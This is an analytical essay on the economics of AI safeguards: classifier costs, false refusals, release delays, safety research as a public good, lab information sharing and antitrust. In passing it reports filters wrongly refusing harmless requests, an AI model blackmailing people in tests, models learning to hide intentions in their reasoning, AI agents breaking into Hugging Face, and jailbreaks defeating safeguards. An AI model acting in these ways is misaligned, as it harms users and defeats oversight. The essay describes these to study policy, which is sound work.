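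*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares that design with three newer ones. It gives each design's cost relative to the old one, so the second column below shows the paper's figures multiplied by 23.7%.

| Design | Extra computing power | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Customer requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 23.7% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
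| One filter that reads both together | 35.6% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, larger one for suspicious exchanges | 6.6% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, separate filter for suspicious exchanges | 0.8% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the cost of the last design at about 1%, which agrees with the table. Testers found one serious weakness in it, compared with five and two in the designs just above. These counts are so small that the differences in strength among the three designs may be due to chance, but the fall in cost is much clearer.

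Screening with a small filter first, along with newer models and other efficiency improvements, reduced the extra compute to 6.6%. The last design cut it to 0.8% by replacing the small filter with a probe, a simple calculation on internal activity the main model has already produced. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate filter with 4 billion parameters. Only about 5.5% of exchanges went on to the separate filter.

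A follower can use the method in the paper to train a probe for its own model. It could then probably filter weapons questions on its own service at a similar running cost. But Anthropic's Fable 5 also filters suspected distillation and requests about cyberattacks and most of biology and chemistry, and the cost of running those filters does not seem to be public.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 at the same price as Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the model. This hints that Fable's extra filters were not expensive to run, although Anthropic may simply have preferred a single price.

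### Staff, tests and compliance

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what a draft of the European Union's AI Act would cost the developer of a general-purpose model. It assumed five extra staff for three to five months, an outside evaluation, and spending on documentation and quality management. The total came to about €820,000 for a model costing €61 million to build and €1.4 million for one costing €2 billion, or 1.34% and 0.07% of the investment. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, so it had a reason to find low costs, but it also used high San Francisco salaries, which raised its estimate.

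These sums leave out the testing that leading labs already did voluntarily, which has since grown. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the last filter in the table above. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards by transferring staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic did not say how many people were involved, and no leading lab seems to publish its total budget for safety staff and testing.

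Other estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act look much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one of up to 17% of an AI system's total cost and another of up to €400,000. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Germany's Federal Statistical Office expected compliance for a high-risk system to cost about $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year after that. These estimates are for individual AI systems, many of which cost far less to build than a frontier model. A compliance bill of €400,000 is 17% of the cost of a €2.4 million product but 0.02% of the cost of a €2 billion model.

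Cost figures for American rules are scarcer. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks but sets no particular standard (California Legislature, 2025), so a developer that already has a safety framework may have little to add. The Legislature's fiscal analysis covers costs to the state, and there seems to be no official estimate of costs to developers.

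A proposed federal reporting rule came with an official estimate of 333 hours of work. AEI, a Washington think tank, called such estimates too low after asking three chatbots, which predicted 280, 380 and 1,140 hours for the first year. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and one was below the official figure. Even the highest estimate is about seven months' work for one person.

Safety research could cost far more than any of this. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes, for modeling purposes, that a lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that this revenue was 1.72 times Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, so 5%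 of that spending would be about $490 million in one quarter. A follower can avoid this cost and still keep every safeguard, because it can read the research that others publish.

### Wrongly refused requests

Filters sometimes block harmless requests, and the customer may then go elsewhere. Anthropic's first filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a refusal rate of 0.05% for their final design, but their own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of customers' requests, so most of the apparent improvement probably comes from different settings or samples.

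Fable 5 launched with much broader filters. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and when they did, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic soon narrowed them. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a cut of about 85% in biology fallbacks to Opus 4.8, and ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reported 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity. The speed of these changes suggests that false alarms were losing Anthropic goodwill, if not sales.

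Safeguards seem to reduce a model's ability only slightly outside the subjects they filter. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research with its safeguards on, while the less restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. This comparison measures the effect of the filters but misses any ability that both models lost in refusal training. Experiments on small models give mixed evidence of that loss. Zhang and colleagues' student models got worse at mathematics, but training on the STAR-1 data did not weaken reasoning.

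Monitoring can also put customers off. Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days by default to look for misuse, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* discusses this rule as a vendor risk. Anthropic has since announced a system that keeps the records on the customer's own infrastructure.

No developer seems to publish how much business it loses in these ways. If Anthropic lost 0.5% of its third-quarter revenue, that would be $85 million, many times the compliance estimates above. Some of that business would go to followers, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in because it could not get help from the leading American models.

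### Delay before release

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of partners in April 2026 and released Fable 5 to everyone on 9 June, once it considered its new safeguards strong enough. Most customers could not buy Anthropic's best model for about two months.

If a general release in April would have raised Anthropic's revenue by a hypothetical 5%, a 60-day delay would have cost about $550 million in sales at the third quarter's rate of about $185 million a day. However, Anthropic might not have had the computing power to serve everyone sooner. Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks model prices, attributes Anthropic's early limits on Fable subscriptions to a shortage of capacity. Even so, a delay could plausibly cost hundreds of times as much as the evaluations that The Future Society priced.

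Prices can also fall quickly while a developer holds back a finished model. OpenAI previewed its small GPT-5.6 Luna model in late June at $6 per million output tokens and had cut the price to $1.20 by the end of July. A follower has less time to spare than a leader because its new model already resembles models the leaders released months earlier.

### The saving for a large and a small developer

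Lost sales and delay reduce what a developer earns. The other two costs determine how much cheaper it could make each unit by dropping its safeguards:

$$\text{saving per unit sold} = m + \frac{F}{Q}$$

Here $m$ is the extra running cost per unit, $F$ is the fixed safety cost per year, and $Q$ is the number of units sold per year. In the example below, a unit is a million tokens and $m$ is 1% of the cost of running the model, as with Anthropic's latest filters. The other inputs are invented.

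| Illustrative figures | Large leader | Small follower |
|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | $10 | $4 |
| Cost of running the model, per unit | $5 | $2 |
| Extra running cost, m | $0.05 | $0.02 |
| Fixed safety cost per year, F | $300 million | $20 million |
| Units sold per year, Q | 6 billion | 50 million |
| Fixed cost per unit, F/Q | $0.05 | $0.40 |
| Saving per unit, m + F/Q | $0.10 | $0.42 |
| Saving as a share of the price | 1% | 10.5% |

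The follower spends a fifteenth as much on safety as the leader but sells less than a hundredth as much. Fixed costs make up half of what the leader would save by skipping safeguards and 95% of what the follower would save.

How much a follower saves by skipping safeguards depends mostly on what adequate ones cost to set up. If $1 million a year were enough, close to The Future Society's figure for the smaller model, the saving would fall to $0.04 per unit, or 1% of the price. If the follower had to match the leader's $300 million, it would need $6 per unit, more than it charges.

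With Anthropic's 2025 filters, the leader would have saved about $1.24 per unit, or 12% of its price, by dropping its safeguards, and the follower's running costs would have exceeded its fixed costs. Cheaper filters have removed most of the saving for a large company, but a small company still has to pay for its staff and tests.

Open release changes who bears these costs. After Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, seven providers soon offered it through the marketplace OpenRouter, mostly at Moonshot's own price. A host that leaves off filters saves on running costs, but not on the developer's fixed costs, which it never paid. Moonshot may have fewer sales of its own over which to spread the cost of safety tests.

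### How much of the price gap safeguards could explain

Willison's records give these prices for late 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Developer | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4 | $20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, from 1 December | Google | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2 | $10 |
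| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the only model in the table from a follower. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, scored it 55 in October, just below Opus 5.5 at 58. Kimi costs half as much as Opus 5.5 and a quarter as much as Fable 5.2.

If Moonshot, like the small follower above, saves 10.5% of its price by leaving safeguards off, paying for them would raise its output price from $10 to $11.05. That would close about a tenth of the gap with Opus 5.5 and 3.5% of the gap with Fable 5.2. These shares would be smaller if Moonshot sells more than that follower or already pays for some safeguards.

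OpenAI's actual prices also suggest that skipping safeguards does little to make a model cheaper. GPT-6.2 Sol costs the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a leading lab can match a follower's price while still covering its own safety costs. Sol is not OpenAI's best model, but OpenAI makes both Sol and Astra, so the fourfold price gap between them is not a gap between a leader and a follower. Anthropic charges 80 times as much for Fable 5.2 as for Haiku 5.5, and safeguards could account for very little of that difference.

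Prices per token can be misleading because some models use many more tokens than others on the same task. Artificial Analysis also reports the cost of running its full set of tests on each model. In autumn 2026, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, this was $2,503 for GLM-5.3, $3,658 for Kimi K3, $5,324 for GPT-6 Astra and $13,129 for Claude Fable 5.1. Google's Gemini 4 Argon cost $2,407, less than either follower's model, but at an introductory price that Google planned to double in December. Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same price per token, but Fable cost about two and a half times as much to run.

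### Where the rest of the gap comes from

Profit margins could explain a large part of the price gap between Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before Anthropic published its accounts, the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was about 44% in the second quarter. If the same margin applied to Fable 5.2 and Anthropic gave it up, the output price would fall from $40 to about $22, closing nearly 60% of the gap.

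Leaders also need that margin to pay for research. Gan calculates from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, cites projections that each frontier model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027.

A follower that copies a leader's capabilities avoids some of these development costs, and the formula applies to them too. If copying saved the small follower in the example $100 million a year, that would be $2 per unit, nearly five times what it saves on safeguards. Copying capabilities could therefore make a model much cheaper even if skipping safeguards did not.

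Efficiency and size also affect how much a model costs to run. OpenAI cut its serving costs by 20%, partly by having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite some of its core code, which is a far larger saving than dropping a filter that costs 1%. Smaller models are usually cheaper to run, but some followers' models are large, such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Some companies also sell at a loss. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, summarises reported accounts showing that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and a loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing power. Meta sold its Muse Spark 1.2 model for $4.25 per million output tokens, or $0.20 to customers who let Meta use their data. Such losses and discounts make it hard to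 infer a company's costs from its list prices, let alone the cost of its safeguards.

### When safeguards pay for themselves

A developer that drops its safeguards may also lose revenue. Customers who each spend at least $100,000 a year bring in 74% of Anthropic's revenue, or $26.1 billion over twelve months, according to Sacra. If good safeguards increased sales to those customers by 1%, the extra $261 million would come close to the $300 million fixed cost in the example, although some of it would be spent on serving the customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that tools addressing customers' concerns were becoming a standard part of a model launch.

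Insurers could add to this incentive by charging less to cover well-protected models, but there seem to be no public figures on such discounts.

Avoiding an incident can also be worth a lot. The dispute with the US government over a jailbreak kept Fable 5 off sale from 12 June to 1 July 2026. Amazon's researchers had used the jailbreak to make Fable find software flaws, but Anthropic says much weaker models could find the same ones. If so, even a minor failure cost Anthropic nearly three weeks of Fable sales. Anthropic's new filter then blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. In July, Willison thought OpenAI was winning users because of uncertainty about access to Fable.

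Followers that release their weights have less to gain from building strong filters. A bank that wants such filters can add its own or buy them from another company hosting the model, and the developer would earn nothing from that sale.

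## Is safety research a public good, and do labs share it?

A developer can avoid paying for safety research by reading what other labs publish. If every lab waited for the others to do this research, the industry would do less of it than the labs would like, and far less than the public would. But a lab can free-ride only on research that others publish, and labs also have reasons to keep their findings to themselves.

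### Why labs might fund too little research

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should buy. To apply his rule to safety research, let $G$ be the amount of research, $B_i(G)$ its value to lab $i$, $P(G)$ its value to the public, and $c$ the cost of one more unit. A lab that considers only its own interests funds research until its own benefit from one more unit, written $B_i'(G)$, has fallen to the cost:

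$$B_i'(G) = c$$

Society gains from further research until everyone's extra benefits, added together, have fallen to the cost:

$$\sum_i B_i'(G) + P'(G) = c$$

Extra benefits normally shrink as research accumulates, so the second condition calls for more research than the first.

Suppose a new method of detecting misuse costs 10 to develop, and saves each of five labs 4 and the public 30. A lab that paid for it alone would lose 6, so no lab would do so. If all five split the cost, each would pay 2 and save 4, for a net gain of 2.

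But each lab would do better if the others paid. If one drops out, the other four pay 2.5 each and still gain 1.5, so they have reason to go ahead, and the dropout gets a benefit of 4 without paying. If a second lab leaves, the remaining three pay 3.33 each and still gain 0.67. If a third leaves, the project ends, because the last two would each have to pay 5 for a benefit of 4. The most likely agreement therefore has three labs paying and two free-riding, if the five can settle who pays before they give up.

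Different numbers give different outcomes:

| Case | Cost | Saving for the labs | Saving for the public | Who would fund it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 4 for each of five | 30 | At least three labs together |
| Expensive method | 25 | 4 for each of five | 30 | No group of labs, since all five together save only 20 |
| One large lab | 10 | 12 for the largest, 2 for each of the others | 30 | The largest lab alone |

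In the second case, society gains twice what the method costs, but a government would have to pay for at least part of it. The third case resembles what the economist Mancur Olson called a privileged group, in which someone gains enough from a public good to supply it alone. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to powerful countries, which might set AI safety standards for their own benefit and also help everyone else. A leading lab with billions of dollars in sales may be in the same position. It would then do the research even though followers used it for free, but it would still pass over projects that mainly benefited the public.

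In 1962, Kenneth Arrow described a further problem with research. Knowledge costs little to pass on, so everyone who can use it should have it, but a company that gives its discoveries away may not recover what it spent on them. If it keeps them secret, it earns more, but fewer people benefit. Arrow expected companies to underfund basic research most of all, because its uses are hard to predict.

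Safety research is therefore a public good only after someone publishes it. A safety method that a few labs share privately is what economists call a "club good", something that many people can use at once but that its owner can withhold from outsiders, such as a subscription journal.

### Best efforts and weakest efforts

Public goods also differ in how people's contributions combine. In 1983, Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island where each landowner builds a stretch of sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are. By contrast, when several anti-missile batteries fire at an incoming missile, a single hit protects everyone.

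Scott Barrett later sorted global public goods along these lines. In his classification, which AI Impacts (2016) applied to advanced AI, defence against asteroids depends on the single best effort, limiting climate change on the total effort, and eradicating a disease on the weakest effort. If $x_i$ is the effort of developer $i$, the resulting safety $S$ is

$$S_{\text{best}} = \max_i x_i \qquad S_{\text{total}} = \sum_i x_i \qquad S_{\text{weakest}} = \min_i x_i$$

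Take five developers whose efforts are 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2:

| Safety depends on | Now | Most careful developer goes from 9 to 10 | Least careful developer goes from 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best effort | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Total effort | 28 | 29 | 29 |
| Weakest effort | 2 | 2 | 3 |

AI Impacts treated the technical problem of controlling a very powerful AI as a best-effort good, and expected that without a race, some country would attempt it for its own benefit. It was writing about governments building superintelligence, but the category also fits much of what companies discover. For example, a team at Anthropic invented a way to filter weapons questions that takes little compute, and any developer can now copy it. The category doesn't fit perfectly, because other labs still have to check that a method works on their own models, and several teams trying different approaches are more likely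 to find a good one.

When the danger is deliberate misuse, safety in use is more like the sea wall, which protects only as well as its lowest section, because an attacker can pick the least protected model. But only models capable enough for the attack matter, so a weak model without safeguards is harmless here. GLM-5.3's safeguards matter a great deal because it writes exploits so well.

The harm from accidents adds up across labs. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the failure was at a leading lab, and better safeguards at Z.ai would not have prevented it. Defensive work can be a best-effort good, because once somebody has fixed a flaw in widely used software and users have installed the fix, no model can exploit that flaw.

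When the outcome depends on the weakest effort, a careful lab gains little by further improving its own safeguards and may gain more by helping the least careful lab. For public goods of this kind, Barrett proposes a universal minimum standard, sometimes with help towards the cost of meeting it. Publishing a method is an easy way to help, but it has no effect on a developer that isn't interested in using it.

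### Reasons to publish

By the time a lab decides whether to publish a method, it has already paid for the research, so it only has to compare what it would gain and lose by publishing.

A lab that shares its safety research may gain by making a rival's accident less likely, since an accident could damage the public trust in AI that all labs rely on. Customers can compare how well chatbots solve a problem by trying several, but serious safety failures are too rare for customers to compare safety the same way.

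Suppose publishing a safety method would cut a rival's chance of a serious accident by one percentage point, and that such an accident would cost the publishing lab $2 billion in sales. Publishing would then save the lab an expected $20 million in sales. If the lab expected to lose $50 million in sales by giving up an advantage, it would keep the method secret unless it had other reasons to publish.

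One reason labs share safety research is to recruit researchers, who build their reputations on published work and may avoid an employer that forbids publishing. A lab that publishes early can also influence what regulators and customers expect of every developer, which benefits the lab if it already meets those expectations.

These incentives encourage labs to share safety research more than to do it. A lab gives up little by sharing a finished method, but when it decides how much research to fund, it counts only the benefit to itself. Labs could therefore share their findings freely and still do too little research.

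### Reasons to withhold

Some safety methods also make a model more capable, a problem that Blomquist and colleagues call "safety-capability entanglement". The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers intended it to make models do what people want, and it then helped turn language models into successful commercial chatbots. DeepSeek's helpfulness scorer, trained on pairs of answers, descends from this method. Research on supervising models that outperform their human supervisors presents the same problem, since better supervision also allows better training.

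Safety can also be a selling point. Businesses want AI agents that do not delete their files, so a lab that knows how to build one may not want its rivals to learn how. Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that makers of self-driving cars were reluctant to share crash data partly because they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. This motive should be weaker for research that mainly protects people other than a lab's customers, because sharing it would lose the lab few sales.

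Publication can also bring bad press. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which Claude blackmailed people in invented scenarios, and attracted hostile coverage that a more secretive lab would have avoided. Some findings, such as a new jailbreak, stay unpublished because they would help attackers, and others because nobody has time to write them up.

### What labs have published

Outsiders do not know how much safety research the labs have done, so they cannot calculate what share the labs publish. Accounts from staff suggest that at least two of the three leading American labs have become more guarded. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made researchers persuade several colleagues before publishing. In July 2025 Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that much of the company's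 safety work remained unpublished. Anthropic's researchers have described more freedom to publish, but say that teams weigh how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it. These are a few people's impressions, and DeepMind's embargo was not specific to safety.

All three labs still publish work that rivals can use. OpenAI warned in 2025 that penalising a model for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning can teach it to hide them, and researchers from several organisations followed with a joint warning. Anthropic has published its filter design, and Google has published its work on probes for Gemini. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses AI models to test other models for bad behaviour, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model for filtering content.

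OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of regulators may have kept them from testing unreleased models, where the results could still change what a lab releases.

Followers use at least some of what the leaders publish. DeepSeek tested R1 on public sets of harmful requests, one of them from Anthropic, and trained a safety scorer on 106,000 examples. Z.ai's screening and monitoring for GLM-5.3 resemble safeguards that leading labs had described earlier, although Z.ai may have developed them independently. Both companies' models did poorly under attack, which suggests that a developer with access to published methods still has to spend time adapting and testing them.

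### The Frontier Model Forum

Labs can share findings that are too sensitive to publish through the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and in March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to exchange three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways to corrupt a model's training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, which could include distillation campaigns.
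- Capabilities of concern, such as skill at cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, or acting without human control.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all for safety or security. For instance, a member may use what it learns to improve its filters or to create training data that corrects a known safety gap. These limits address the worry that a rival will use safety findings to make a stronger model, but outsiders cannot check whether members follow them.

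The agreement covers the dangers on which the labs have least reason to compete, and it seems to have produced some results. Members have exchanged jailbreak collections and better safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They have also used shared information to develop test data and guidance on prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no measurements, and its members have an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how the exchange operates.

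Members also jointly support the Forum's AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research on the risks of frontier models, much as the five labs in the example might split the cost. The Forum dates the fund's first grants to April 2024 and announced new recipients in December 2025.

No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum, so the exchange does not reach the followers whose safeguards worry the leaders most. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier developers. It also wants to distribute tools too sensitive for general release. If public safety depends on the weakest effort, this expansion could do more good than further exchanges among the six current members. It would also be riskier, because a list of working jailbreaks is dangerous if handled carelessly.

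The Forum warns that even inside such an arrangement, companies will share less if they expect legal liability, penalties or a loss of competitive advantage. It therefore recommends keeping voluntary exchanges separate from compulsory incident reports to governments. Separation would encourage companies to be candid with each other, but it could leave a regulator unaware of early warnings that every member had seen.

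### Antitrust doubts

Antitrust law gives labs little excuse for keeping research secret. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against restraints of trade, applies to agreements between companies, so it doesn't stop a lab from publishing a paper on its own.

The legality of joint work is less certain. Courts treat price fixing and similar deals as automatically illegal, but they judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Felstead argues that even the possibility of an investigation can deter labs from cooperation that a court would have allowed.

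An agreement to pause development is the hardest case. Under such an agreement, a lab whose model failed a safety test would notify the others, and all of them would stop developing that kind of model until they had adequate protections. Barrett would class this as mutual restraint, a good that people supply by not doing something, and each lab would be tempted to continue while the others waited. A court might also treat the pause as an agreement among competitors to restrict output, which antitrust law exists to prevent.

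The issue reached the courts in September 2026. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. Within days, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reported the claim that this could harm paying subscribers. The accusation alone doesn't prove that the companies broke the law, but other labs will notice that cooperation can lead to a lawsuit.

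OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also want to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokerage firms. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. The labs first wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

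Felstead sets out four ways to reduce the legal uncertainty:

| Proposal | Effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The act already guarantees the rule of reason for joint research and can reduce damages; an amendment could cover pauses linked to a specific danger | Congress would have to act |
| Copy the exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Labs could exchange information about AI threats without antitrust liability | Congress would have to act |
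| Issue new guidelines on cooperation between competitors | Companies would know what the agencies consider acceptable | Private plaintiffs could still sue |
| Ask the Justice Department for a business review | The department would say how it views one particular plan | The answer covers only that plan |

If the labs in the example formed a joint venture to develop their method, the venture could probably qualify under the research act as it stands. An agreement to pause could not qualify, because the act excludes agreements that restrict output.

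The agencies withdrew their old guidelines in December 2024 and asked for public comments on new ones in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to create explicit safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center, a pro-market research centre, asked for more certainty about joint standards and safety testing.

A broad exemption has met much more resistance. Senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill at an earlier stage of negotiations (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). AI companies then asked for a wider one that would permit a coordinated slowdown, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had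 opposed withdrawing the old guidelines. But he doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety regulation and permission to agree limits with one another (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Critics outside government were equally suspicious. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

Most of the antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought that guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that suppress competition. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect the public. The Court rejected that defence, so labs could not count on a judge to accept safety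 as a reason for slowing down together.

Existing antitrust law may leave enough room for labs to cooperate on most safety research. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs can already do more together than the debate over a waiver suggests. Antitrust doubts are a plausible obstacle to joint pauses and perhaps to tests of unreleased models, but they do not explain why a lab does not publish a finished paper. An American exemption also would not oblige a follower in Beijing to cooperate.

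### Could shared research slow only the careful labs?

Some advocates of AI regulation fear that more safety research could make an unregulated industry more dangerous, because only careful labs would adopt the new safeguards and slow down. A lab that falls behind attracts less investment and has weaker models to help with its own research, so on this view the gap would widen until a reckless lab had the most powerful models.

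Whether safety research puts a careful lab at a disadvantage depends on what the research produces. Suppose every lab releases a model every 12 weeks. If researchers show that four more weeks of testing are needed, a careful lab that adds them drops from about 4.3 releases a year to 3.25. But if researchers find a way to do four weeks of existing tests in one, its cycle shortens to nine weeks and it makes about 5.8 releases a year. A reckless lab that never ran those tests gains nothing from the discovery.

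Anthropic's filters are an example of the helpful kind. Because they now cost little to run, careful labs give up less by using them, and a reluctant follower has less reason to leave them out. Research that makes models more reliable can also win customers, so even a reckless lab may adopt it. New tests for rare catastrophes fit the pessimistic argument better, because they take time and few customers would notice if a lab skipped them.

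The predicted gap has not yet appeared among the leaders. Anthropic is still one of the leading labs, even though it held Mythos Preview back from most customers in 2026. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the argument is about what happens as models do more of the research.

Research also makes regulation possible, because a government cannot require tests that don't exist or judge safeguards that nobody knows how to measure. The pessimists themselves propose putting more money into policy work, ideally without taking it from research.

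## Do followers without safeguards weaken the leaders' own?

If a follower offers a similar model with few restrictions, a leader may loosen its own safeguards to keep its customers. It may also decide that its safeguards no longer prevent much harm, because an attacker it turns away can use the follower's model instead. All three leading American labs have written some version of this second argument into their safety frameworks.

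### Customers who dislike restrictions

The commercial pressure depends on how good the alternative is. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at agentic work for roughly half the running cost. CAISI's tests put it further behind the leading models, but a security team whose requests a leader's filters often blocked could still have found it good enough.

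In the same month, OpenAI made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). OpenAI may have been responding to another leader, since the new version also beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. A more permissive model also doesn't necessarily help attackers, because OpenAI and Anthropic both make organisations register before using their strongest models for exploits, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes. A leader can therefore relax its rules for customers it has checked and keep them for everyone else.

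A leader can also make its filters more accurate. Outsiders have trouble telling this apart from loosening them, because both reduce the number of blocked requests. A tester would have to attack the filters before and after the change to tell which had happened.

Followers could also take enough business to shrink the leaders' safety budgets. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, is very uncertain how much of the market "good enough" commoditized AI will capture. It adds that having many suppliers could make it harder for developers to coordinate on safety.

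### The argument from added risk

The other argument is about harm, and would apply even if no customer left. Labs call it marginal risk, meaning the risk that one more model adds to what already exists. Let $A$ be the number of successful attacks that people would carry out with the leader's model if it had no safeguards, and suppose that the safeguards block them all. A share $s$ of the blocked attackers switch to an unprotected model, where their chance of success is $r$ times what it would have been with the leader's. The safeguards then prevent

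$$A(1 - s\,r)$$

attacks. With invented figures and $A = 100$:

| Situation | Share who switch, s | Relative success, r | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unprotected rival | 0 | n/a | 100 |
| Equally capable rival, everyone switches | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equally capable rival, half switch | 0.5 | 1 | 50 |
| Weaker rival, half switch | 0.5 | 0.4 | 80 |

The argument's arithmetic is correct, but a leader's safeguards become useless only in the second case. In the other cases they prevent less harm than before, and the leader has to decide whether they are still worth keeping.

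The argument also applies only to deliberate misuse. Unprotected rival models don't reduce the harm from accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, so a leader still has just as much reason to contain its own models.

### What the three frameworks allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit clause. It applies if another frontier developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that subject, but only if it

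- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- publicly acknowledges the change; and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this.

Critics objected to the clause within a day of its publication, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI presents the last condition as a protection against a race to the bottom, but it would do little if the rival had almost no safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques usually defeated the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, so OpenAI could weaken its own a great deal and still be stricter than Z.ai. The main restraints are OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk and the embarrassment of announcing the change publicly.

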